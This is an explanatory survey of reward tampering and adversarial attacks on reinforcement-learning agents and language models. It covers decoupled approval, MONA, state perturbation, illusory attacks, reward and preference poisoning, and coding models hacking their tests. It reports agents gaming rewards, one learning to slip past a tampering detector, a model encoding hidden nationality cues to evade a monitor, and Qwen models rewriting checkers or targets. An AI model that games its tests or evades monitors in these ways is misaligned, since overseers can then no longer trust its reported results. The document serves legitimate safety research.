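The difficulty is knowing which sources to trust. The agent never observes its true reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to it, and the designers have to specify the relation. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this describes honest feedback, not feedback the agent has corrupted. If the specification is wrong, the agent may accept a false report or dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

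A *counterfactual* agent removes the need to specify this relation. It predicts what rule the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that rule. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a rule rewarding diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Its real actions cannot change which rule the user would have given under the harmless policy. However, the prediction is reliable only if corrections work the same way in the real world as in the hypothetical one. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

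Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, but an agent might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. Such agents may also take more care to avoid side effects, because they can anticipate several possible future rules and one of those rules might penalise them. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then switch it off without resistance.

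### Rewards based on history or beliefs

A robot that judges future outcomes by its current scoring rule can still gain by playing a recording to its camera, because the recording earns points under that rule. Protecting the inputs requires basing the score on something better than the latest image.

A *history-based* rule takes into account everything the agent has observed and done. If that history includes the robot carrying a screen to the camera, the rule can discount the images that follow. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable rule exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the rule can stop giving reward once the agent departs from that policy. In the grid with fake diamonds, such a rule would reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping, and would stop rewarding it if it made a detour to tape pictures to the lens.

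This proof has little practical use, since a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful rule would have to recognise a completed task even if the agent found a new way to complete it. A history-based rule also can't stop the agent from replacing it, because the original rule no longer assigns the points once the agent has substituted another. To prevent replacement, designers would have to combine the rule with one of the earlier designs.

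A *belief-based* rule, which Bill Hibbard proposed, bases reward on the agent's own estimate of the state. Many agents keep such an estimate to predict what they will observe next. A robot that has put up a screen can predict that taking it down would reveal parcels still on the loading dock. Its estimate therefore still places them there, and the false image brings no reward. In the grid, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so a model that predicts future observations has to keep track of the real ones.

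The rule now has to interpret the agent's estimate correctly. Suppose the estimate is a pair of numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means that the parcels are probably on the shelves. If retraining reverses the order of the numbers, the same rule will reward the opposite behaviour. The agent may resist retraining if it plans for this, but not if it ignores it. Even if the order never changes, the agent could exploit the rule by entering a belief state that the rule interprets wrongly. The estimate also has to represent the task, which requires that some possible observation would reveal whether the task is done.

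In the tomato garden, the method that checks each new experience worked only after the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked which plants really had water, even when the bucket was over its head. The experiment shows that an accurate model can remove the benefit of input tampering, but not that an agent will learn such a model by itself.

### Grading an action the agent did not take

The last design changes what the feedback is about. It starts from the *corrupt-feedback MDP* of Kumar and colleagues, which extends an ordinary MDP with questions, answers and errors in the answers:

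1. In state *S_t*, the agent takes an action *A_t* and submits a query *K_t*.
2. The supervisor gives the answer *D* = *δ*(*S_t*, *K_t*), where *δ* is a feedback function that the agent's designer chooses.
3. The action changes the state to *S_{t+1}*, and the agent receives *c*(*S_{t+1}*, *K_t*, *D*), where *c* is a corruption function.

The true reward is used only to evaluate the agent. Unlike the 2017 corrupt-reward MDP, this model allows any kind of feedback, including advice and demonstrations, and the query can be about something the agent isn't doing.

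*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses approval as the feedback. For each query, the supervisor grades how good a possible action would be in the present state, including its later consequences. Since the grade already covers the future, the agent only has to maximise its next grade. This *myopic* training removes the incentive to set up a chance to tamper later, but the agent can still gain from an action that inflates its grade immediately.

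If a supervisor graded each action before the agent took it, the action could not affect its own grade, but the agent would have to wait for the grade each time. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, performs one and receives a grade for the other.

One version of the method uses policy gradients, a standard technique that raises an action's probability in proportion to its grade. Let *a* be the action the agent performs, *k* the action the supervisor grades, and *θ* the parameters of the policy π. If *c* now stands for the error that the performed action adds to the grade, the update to *θ* is proportional to

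(*δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*),

where ∇ gives the direction of change in *θ* that most increases what follows it. If *c* depends on *a* but not on *k*, the expected update is

E[*δ*(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)].

The expectation of the error term splits into two factors because the agent draws *k* independently of *a*. The last factor is the sum over all actions of π(*k*|*s*) × ∇π(*k*|*s*)/π(*k*|*s*), which is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1 whatever *θ* is, so the gradient is 0. The error therefore averages to zero, leaving the update the agent would get from accurate grades.

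### When the error depends on the graded action

Suppose a manager grades the warehouse robot through a terminal, giving 1 for shelving a parcel and 0 for tampering with the terminal. Tampering adds 10 to the next grade on the screen. A single number *z* sets the odds of tampering, and the robot is currently equally likely to tamper or shelve. At these odds, and with a learning step of 1, each update adds half the grade to *z* if the graded action is tampering and subtracts half the grade if it is shelving. The table compares an error that affects every grade equally with one that affects only grades for tampering.

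| Performed | Graded | Equal error: grade | Equal error: change in *z* | Error only on tampering: grade | Error only on tampering: change in *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 | 10 | +5 |
| Tampering | Shelving | 11 | −5.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Shelving | Tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelving | Shelving | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | −0.25 | | +1 |

With an equal error, the average change is −0.25, the same as with accurate grades, so the robot learns to tamper less. If the manager had graded the action the robot performed, only the rows where both actions match would have occurred, and the average change would have been +2.25.

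If the error raises only the grades for tampering, decoupling fails and the robot learns to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. For example, a robot might persuade its manager that tampering is harmless, which raises the grade for tampering specifically. Jamming the terminal so that it always shows 10 doesn't cause this problem, because grades for shelving and tampering are then equally high. The jam slows learning without favouring either action.

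Even then, decoupling helps if tampering starts out rare, because the error matters only when the robot draws tampering both times. In this example, the average change in *z* is positive only if the robot already tampers more than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a guarantee is possible in general, but they don't prove one. Their existing proofs also assume accurate grades, and the supervisor may find it harder to judge an action without ever seeing its results.

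Independent draws aren't always enough, either, as Uesato and colleagues found when they applied the method to Q-learning. When the policy favours tampering, the action the agent takes and the action it asks about both tend to be tampering, so most grades for tampering arrive while the scores are inflated. This raises the agent's estimate of tampering's value, even though asking about tampering doesn't itself inflate the scores. The remedy is to give more weight to grades for actions the agent seldom asks about. In a simple two-state environment, the agent preferred the intended action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with this correction, in 15 without it, and in none with ordinary approval.

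### The movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, where the distance between two blocks, a base and a value marker, stores the agent's feedback. Moving the marker corrupts the next reading, while moving the base corrupts every later reading in the episode.

The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. For comparison, one agent learned directly from the true reward instead of through the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them.

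| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

With policy gradients, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of the agent that had nothing to gain from it. But switching to approval and myopic training accounted for most of the reduction, from 78 to 18 percent, and decoupling only for the further drop to 6 percent. The approval was also unusually good because it came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true reward, and no real project would have such an expert. However, the network wasn't designed to penalise tampering,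 so the low rates don't depend on detecting it.

The results are averages over two training runs, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percent between runs, except under ordinary reward, where they varied by 20 percent across three runs. The detector clearly didn't help, but the difference between 78 and 84 percent is therefore too small to show that it made matters worse.

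The researchers trained the detector on examples of agents that did and didn't tamper, and when they tested it on a different ordinary agent, it missed none of the tampering. They then trained a new agent, subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever the detector suspected tampering and ending the episode if the detector put the probability above one half. This agent could still gain reward by tampering, and it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. When the researchers added the same detector to the agent with nothing to gain by tampering, its accidental tampering fell from 6 to 2 percent.

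Decoupling made no visible difference in a different task, where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The expert in that task did penalise tampering, and every agent trained on approval tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, compared with 68 percent under ordinary reward. Decoupling helped much more in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments where tampering could add more to the grades than the task was worth. The decoupled agent reached at least 80 percent of its supervisor's return in all of them, while the agent with ordinary approval did so in 35 percent.

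### From blocks to language models

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues applied part of this approach to language models. Their method, MONA, combines myopic training with approval based on an action's expected future effects, but it grades the action the model actually takes. Training ignores the action's actual effects on later states and rewards, so the model gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step, though it can still gain by fooling whoever grades the current step.

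In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, each step was trained only on its own reward. The observed reward was lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. The model was already good at programming, so they first prompted it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for training to improve it, which makes the starting point somewhat artificial.

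In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but said that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed the stated nationality, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

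The source of the approval was crucial. In a variant related to decoupled approval, Farquhar and colleagues graded each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the outcome. The hidden signals returned because the frozen copy also responded to the tone, so grading by outcomes restored the path that myopic training was meant to cut. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out.

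This restriction keeps an agent from learning a brilliant strategy if its overseer sees no merit in it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players and helped win the game. Their method also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as writing a program that checks for the expected tests and prints the answers. In early 2025, they thought the systems of the time probably didn't need the method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* nevertheless singles it out as the notable exception among methods of limiting optimisation, most of which nobody had tested in frontier systems.

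It is less clear how well MONA works when the approval has to be learned. Heath (2026) examined this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the grid where an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. In the original results, a neural-network agent with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of episodes, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with networks that had learned to predict intended and hacked behaviour from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the absence of hacking may only mean that it had not yet learned to do much.

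## What changes when an outsider controls what the agent sees?

Designs such as decoupled approval remove an agent's incentive to falsify its own score. They don't help when a stranger swaps two aisle signs, because the robot had no part in the swap and gains nothing from it. If the robot earns points only for parcels in their proper aisles, it loses points because of the swap. The robot has no bad incentive to correct, but it still needs a way to act well on false information.

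### Acting on a false state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this problem as a *state-adversarial MDP*. They add an adversary to an ordinary MDP, and for each state *s* they define a set *B*(*s*) of states that the adversary may show the agent instead. Each step has four parts:

1. The world is in state *s*.
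2. The adversary picks a state *ν*(*s*) from *B*(*s*) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent chooses an action *a* with probability π(*a*|*ν*(*s*)), as if the false state were the true one.
4. The true state *s* and the action determine the reward and the next state.

For a car that navigates by GPS, *B*(*s*), the set of observations the adversary can show in state *s*, might contain every position within a few metres of the real one. The car may steer into a wall because it acts on a false position, but the adversary has not moved the wall. Without a limit such as *B*(*s*), the adversary could show the agent anything and the problem would become trivial. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

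The model is roughly the reverse of a corrupt-reward MDP, in which the agent knows its true state but may observe a false reward. It also differs from input tampering, where the agent causes the false signal and earns reward from it. In a partially observable MDP, the agent also can't observe its state directly, but each observation has a fixed probability, whereas an adversary can study the agent's policy and pick the most damaging observation.

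### A good policy that earns nothing

A small example shows how large the damage can be. A robot moves between three rooms on a circular route. It earns a point by moving from room 1 to the next room, or by staying in room 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. Each point counts 1 percent less than a point one step earlier, so a robot that earns a point at every step forever has a return of 100. The adversary may show the robot any of the three rooms at any time.

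With no adversary, the best policy is to move on from room 1 and stay in room 2, which earns a return of 100. The adversary can reduce this to zero by showing room 2 when the robot is in room 1, and room 1 when it is anywhere else. The robot then stays in room 1 and moves on from every other room, including room 2. The same trick works on any fixed policy that stays in some rooms and moves on in others, so the only fixed policies that earn anything are always staying and always moving on. The adversary can't fool a robot that ignores what it sees and tosses a coin at every step.

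| Policy | Return from room 1 | From room 2 | From room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally best, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Normally best, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A biased coin does better than a fair one. If the robot stays four times out of five, whatever it sees, its return is about 60 from every room.

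An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues use the three rooms to prove that this can fail with an adversary. Always staying earns 100 from rooms 2 and 3, so a best policy must also earn 100 there. That takes a point at every step, which the robot can get only if it always stays when it sees room 2 or room 3. The coin earns something from room 1, so a best policy must too. It must therefore sometimes move on when it sees room 1. But then the adversary can show room 1 to a robot that is really in room 2, and the return from room 2 falls below 100.

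The proof covers policies that depend only on the current observation, and it defines the best policy as one that does at least as well as any other from every starting room. Even when no policy meets that standard, a designer who knows how often the robot starts in each room can compare policies by their average return.

### How much can a false observation cost?

When the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is comparatively easy because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. The adversary's actions are the false states it can show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An optimal adversary therefore exists, and standard methods can find it.

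Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let *D* be the *total variation distance* between two sets of action probabilities, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of actions. If a robot turns left 70 percent of the time in one state and 60 percent in another, and otherwise turns right, *D* is 0.1. The most return that the policy can lose to an adversary, from any starting state, is then at most

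*α* × (the largest *D* between a true state *s* and any state in *B*(*s*)),

where *α* = 2[1 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)²] × (the size of the largest reward) and *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

The coin-tossing robot behaves identically everywhere, so its *D* is 0 and the theorem correctly implies that it loses nothing. For most other policies, the limit is too loose to be useful. In the three rooms, *γ* is 0.99 and *α* is about 19,800, but no policy there can lose more than 100. The theorem's limit is below 100 only if the action probabilities vary by less than about half a percentage point.

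It is mainly used to guide training. For each state the agent visits, the method looks for the allowed false state that would change the agent's action the most, then adds a penalty proportional to that change. One version searches with noisy gradient steps. Another calculates an upper limit on how far any state in *B*(*s*) could move the network's output, which sometimes proves that the action can't change at all. Training balances the penalty against the ordinary reward, so the agent doesn't end up choosing actions at random.

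This was a clear advance in 2020. The table gives average rewards for three simulated walking robots. The adversary could shift each rescaled sensor reading by up to 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two. Each attack figure is the lowest from five kinds of attack, and the penalised agents used the noisy search.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
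|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

In the game *Pong*, an adversary that could change each pixel's brightness by 1/255 of its range cut an ordinary agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. The penalised agent still scored 21. For the version that calculates upper limits, Zhang and colleagues proved that no allowed change would have altered any of the agent's actions in the test games. In *RoadRunner*, the same kind of proof covered only 47.5 percent of actions. Simply training on attacked observations, the older remedy, often backfired. A Hopper agent that was attacked for half of its training scored 174 even without an attack.

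This kind of test reveals only the weaknesses that its attacks exploit. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated the adversary's problem as an MDP and trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. Earlier attacks had made some simulated robots stop moving, while the learned adversary made them run the wrong way. It also exposed weaknesses in agents that had trained with the penalty, so the 2020 figures had made those agents look safer than they were.

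The 2021 paper also showed that neural networks are only part of the problem. In a small grid with traps, an agent with no neural network and a perfect policy repeatedly walked into a trap when an adversary could shift its apparent position by one cell. Smoothing a network's responses can't fix this, because the policy leaves no margin for error. A policy that used past observations was robust against the same adversary. Similarly, a warehouse robot that remembers just leaving aisle 3 has good reason to doubt a sign that puts it in aisle 9. The paper therefore alternated between training agents with memory and training their adversaries, and this outperformed the penalty in a few tasks.

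### Guarantees against every attack within a limit

*Certification* uses a calculation, rather than a list of attacks, to find a return that the agent will reach on average against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues could certify individual actions but thought it impossible to certify the total reward in most tasks. Later researchers certified it by *smoothing* the policy, which means adding random noise to each observation before the agent acts on it.

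Suppose a position sensor reads 5.0, an outsider shifts the reading to 5.1, and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy then receives a reading from somewhere around 5.0 or somewhere around 5.1, and the two ranges overlap almost entirely. If *ε* is the size of the shift and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise, the total variation distance between the two is

2Φ(*ε*/2*σ*) − 1,

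where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. In this example, the distance is about 0.08. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 100, one such shift can lower its average by at most 8 points, whatever the policy does with the reading. More noise improves the guarantee but also gives the agent a worse view of the world when nobody is attacking.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends these certificates to designers who care about bad outcomes as well as averages. Its measure is approximately the average return plus *β*/2 times the return's variance, where *β* is negative for a cautious designer. With *β* = −0.1, for example, a policy that averages 50 with a variance of 100 scores about 45.

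Li and colleagues trained agents with different degrees of caution on two standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem. Cautious training generally raised the certified return, especially when the adversary had a large budget, and even when the certificate concerned only the average. Past a certain point, more caution lowered it because the policies became too conservative.

These certificates hold only while the total falsification over an episode stays within a limit, so a small falsification repeated for long enough can exceed it. A shift of 0.1 at each of 100 steps counts as 10 if the limit is on the sum of the shifts, or as 1 if it is on the square root of the sum of their squares. Li and colleagues calculate their bounds as if the outsider falsified only the first observation. They follow earlier work, including a proof for a similar method that an adversary who spreads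 the falsification over many steps can be treated as one who does it all at the start. They estimate the returns from sampled runs, so each guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence.

### Small numbers and large differences in meaning

A numerical limit on how much an observation can change describes a noisy sensor reasonably well but a deliberately misleading sign poorly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that recent defences for agents that see images had looked strong partly because the attacks used to test them hardly changed what the images meant. In a driving simulator, small changes to every pixel made the picture grainy, but it still showed the pedestrians on the crossing.

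Sun and colleagues dropped the numerical limit and instead required the false image to be realistic and fit what the agent had recently observed, such as a view of the same crossing without pedestrians. These images cut the agents' reward by more than half and defeated every defence the researchers tried, including training penalties like the one from 2020 and newer methods that use an image generator to turn a suspicious observation back into a normal one. The newer methods have little to correct when the false image already looks normal. The outsider in these tests knew the agent's policy and defences and could see the true state at every moment. This suits a worst-case test, but most outsiders would have less knowledge and access.

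Enlarging *B*(*s*) to include such images would not solve the problem. The training penalty pushes the agent towards the same action for every state in the set, which is sensible if the set contains slightly different readings of one position, because they all call for the same action. But if the set contains both a crossing with a pedestrian and an empty one, the car has to brake at both or at neither. A warehouse robot that responded identically to "aisle 4" and "aisle 7" would be safe from the stranger with the signs, but it couldn't use aisle signs to deliver parcels. Text that an outsider plants in a language model's input creates the same difficulty.

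When the right action depends on what the outsider has falsified, the agent needs other evidence, such as a map, a barcode on the shelf or its memory of the route. It could also try to notice that something is wrong and call for help.

### A false world that looks normal

Whether the agent can detect tampering depends on how closely the false observations match what it would normally see. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) study an agent that records everything it observes and does, and tests the record for signs of an adversary. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the probability distribution of falsified records is from that of normal ones. If the divergence is zero, no test of the record can do better than guessing.

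The simplest example has a single step. The world starts in the first of two states a third of the time and in the second otherwise, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. A crude adversary always shows the agent the wrong state, which reduces the average return from 1 to 0. But over 300 rounds, the agent then sees the first state about 200 times instead of the expected 100, so counting how often each state appears is enough to detect the adversary.

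A more careful adversary shows the second state in all 100 rounds that begin in the first, and the first state in half of the 200 rounds that begin in the second. The agent sees the first state 100 times and the second 200 times, just as it would without tampering. But it is right in only 100 of the 300 rounds, and its average return falls to 1/6. A longer record wouldn't help, because every frequency in it would still be normal. The agent is in much the same position as the robot in Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds, where two different worlds produced identical observations.

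Detection still limits the damage here, even though it catches nobody. The careful adversary had to show the true state in a third of the rounds to keep the frequencies right, so the return didn't fall to zero.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained adversaries for four simulated control tasks to do as much harm as possible while keeping the divergence small. An automatic detector, set to raise a false alarm 3 percent of the time, caught older kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the new ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also recognised the older attacks, but they called videos of the new attacks suspicious about as often as videos with no attack. With only ten people, this is weak evidence that humans can't detect the new attacks.

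The agents in this study received no separate reward signal once deployed. That assumption is essential, because in the one-step example an agent that saw its real rewards would soon notice that its choices no longer earned reward. Similarly, the warehouse owners may not be able to tell from the robot's own record that a stranger has swapped the signs, but anyone who checks the shelves without relying on those signs will find parcels in the wrong aisles. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend building better detectors and also protecting the observation channel itself, which in the warehouse could mean bolting the signs to the shelves.

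Knowing about the attack doesn't always help either. A robot that knows the stranger always swaps signs 4 and 7 can read each as the other. But if the stranger tosses a coin every night to decide whether to swap them, the robot can know the whole strategy and still be unable to tell which aisle is which. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) prove more generally that random falsification can leave an agent in training with no information about which world it is in, so it will lose some reward whatever defence it uses.

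### Poisoning the reward

An outsider can also poison the reward an agent learns from, as the stranger did by hanging a photograph of busy shelves in front of the scoring camera. This can leave the agent with a flawed objective even after the attack ends.

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) examine when an outsider can control a learner with little total change to its rewards. They call a task *attackable* if the outsider can make any competent learner follow a chosen policy in nearly every episode, while the total amount by which the false rewards differ from the true ones grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

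Suppose a robot is learning whether to carry loads of 1, 2 or 3 kilograms, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 3 points. It assumes the reward changes linearly with weight. An outsider who wants it to carry the lightest load can leave the reward for 1 kilogram alone and report 0 points for 2 kilograms and −1 for 3. The outsider has to alter the reward only when the robot tries a heavier load, which happens less often as the robot learns to avoid those loads.

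The outsider can't make the same robot prefer 2 kilograms without repeatedly altering the reward. The reward for that load has to stay at 2 points, or the outsider would have to alter it every time the robot did as intended. But the robot assumes that reward follows a straight line as weight increases, and any straight line through that point gives at least 2 points to either the lighter load or the heavier one, so 2 kilograms can't be strictly best. This assumption protects the robot, although nobody designed it as a defence.

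Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this reasoning into an exact test for *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The test checks whether false rewards could match the true ones wherever the chosen policy goes, while making every alternative action there worse by some margin. If such rewards exist, the task is attackable. If they don't, an attack requires a lot of tampering, even against an ordinary learning algorithm with no defences. The researchers also applied the test to more complex tasks by first learning a linear approximation of each. It distinguished the vulnerable cases from the resistant ones, but a guarantee for the approximation may not hold for the original task.

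### Learning to distrust the reward

Freezing an agent's policy normally stops reward poisoning, except when the agent learns *in context*. Such an agent's network no longer changes, but it takes a record of past actions and rewards as input when choosing the next action, so false rewards in that record can mislead the agent long after training. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) developed a defence for such agents in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*.

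The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had already learned to predict the best action from a record of past actions. It was then trained alongside a population of attackers. In each round, the attackers learned to falsify rewards in ways that lowered the agent's true reward, and the agent learned to pick the best action from the falsified record.

In the main test, the agent chose 500 times among five options with different average payouts, and an attacker could falsify the reward in 40 percent of the steps. The researchers measured regret, the true reward that the agent missed. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. The defended agent's regret was 24.2, compared with 63.6 for the same transformer without the extra training and between 86 and 106 for four standard algorithms. Two of those algorithms were designed to withstand corrupted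 rewards. The defended agent also had the lowest regret when the attackers had trained against one of the other agents instead.

The defence performed slightly worse than the undefended transformer when nobody was attacking, with a regret of 13.0 compared with 11.5. It was also no better than the other methods against rewards falsified at random.

The defended agent's main weakness was an attacker that adapted to its past choices. In a separate test, such an attacker raised the agent's regret to 88.1, close to the undefended transformer's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers lowered it to 37.1, but regret without an attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3. Designers therefore have to guess what kind of attacker they will face. They also need practice tasks whose best action they already know, which are easy to produce for a game with five options but hard for most real work.

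### Flipped preferences

Language models often learn from human preferences instead of numerical rewards. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, each training example has two answers to a prompt and a label that marks the better one. An outsider who flips some of the labels poisons the feedback. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't try to find the flipped labels.

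Their method gives each pair a score for how much a flip could change the training update. The score depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the label favours, so an outsider can't alter it by flipping the label. If the designers think an outsider may have flipped up to *K* labels, the method removes the *K* pairs with the highest scores. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

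Suppose up to 100 of 10,000 pairs can have their labels flipped, and the 100 most influential pairs each have a score of 1. With no defence, the flips could shift the average update by up to 0.01. If the method removes those 100 pairs and the highest remaining score is 0.5, the flips can shift it by only about 0.005. But removing pairs also changes the update, even if no labels were flipped. Yang and colleagues' general formula bounds this change at 0.015, so the total could be up to about 0.02, twice the worst case with no defence.

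The guarantee alone therefore doesn't show that the defence helps, and Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't rank the methods. Removing pairs may do much less harm than the formula allows if the model can learn the same preferences from the remaining pairs. In their experiments, removal helped most when the outsider had concentrated the flips on the most influential pairs. The theory covers only a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features, and the tests on neural networks were small and preliminary.

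## What kind of failure is it when a language model edits its own tests?

A language model that writes programs is usually rewarded for passing automatic tests, and it can often reach the files that contain them. If it rewrites the tests so that any program passes, it has tampered with its scoring rule. Writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers is specification gaming, because the tests themselves are unchanged. Many papers call both reward hacking, but a remedy that sharply reduces one can leave most of the other in place.

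### How tests become a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how to build such a training task. The task starts from a bug fix that programmers made to a real project. An automatic process separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its faulty state. The model must then write its own fix. A script runs the tests and returns "pass" or "fail", which becomes the reward. Before the task is used, the process checks that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code.

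That check shows the tests can tell one bad program from one good one, but they may still accept other bad programs. The model may also be able to change the tests, because they are in the project where it works. The team reviewed a Qwen model's training attempts and found that the model fitted its program to the visible tests in 30 percent of attempts, tampered with the tests in 3.7 percent and tampered with the software that runs them in 8.3 percent.

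These attempts passed 52, 47 and 41 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts. The team had already closed some known loopholes and takes the low pass rates as a sign that closing them made the tricks less effective. But the model may have used tricks mainly on problems it couldn't solve, which would lower the pass rates even if the tricks helped.

### Would a wrong answer still fail?

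*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of hard-coding. The visible tests required a function to return 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]. Qwen3-8B wrote a program that returned 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for any other. The tests ran as written and accurately recorded the output, so the program would have failed if it had returned 7 for the first list. This is gaming because the program exploits the tests' coverage of only two lists.

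A model that makes the test function always report success no longer has to get anything right. Some exploits have this effect without touching the test file, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists three of them:

- The program quits before any check runs.
- The program returns a special object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.
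- An added configuration file turns failures into passes when the test software reports its results.

All three cases are tampering, because a wrong answer would pass in each. The special object is the least clear case, because the test runs as written on the program's real output. But the test relies on an ordinary comparison between two values, and the model has replaced that comparison with its own.

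### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues built a small task that lets a model either solve a puzzle or change how the puzzle is scored. The puzzle is the game Countdown, in which the player combines several numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model receives two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns both files and can change anything in them.

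The observed reward depends on whether the returned function accepts the answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting. The true reward, which the researchers used only for evaluation, depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle. They count an attempt as a hack if it passes the returned test without solving that puzzle. In the prompt, they told the model that it would earn a reward only if the test passed, and they did not forbid changes to the tests. Hacks in this setting are therefore weak evidence that a model would disobey a clear instruction.

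In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. One solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. Qwen2.5-7B didn't find it and tampered with the scoring rule, rewriting the checking function to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-3B found a way to make 175 and changed the target to 175. This was input tampering, because the
 scoring rule stayed the same but was given a false target.

Each model had settled on its own method. When they always chose their most likely output, the larger model hacked in 96.3 percent of attempts, nearly always by disabling the check, and the smaller model hacked in 60.7 percent, always by moving the target.

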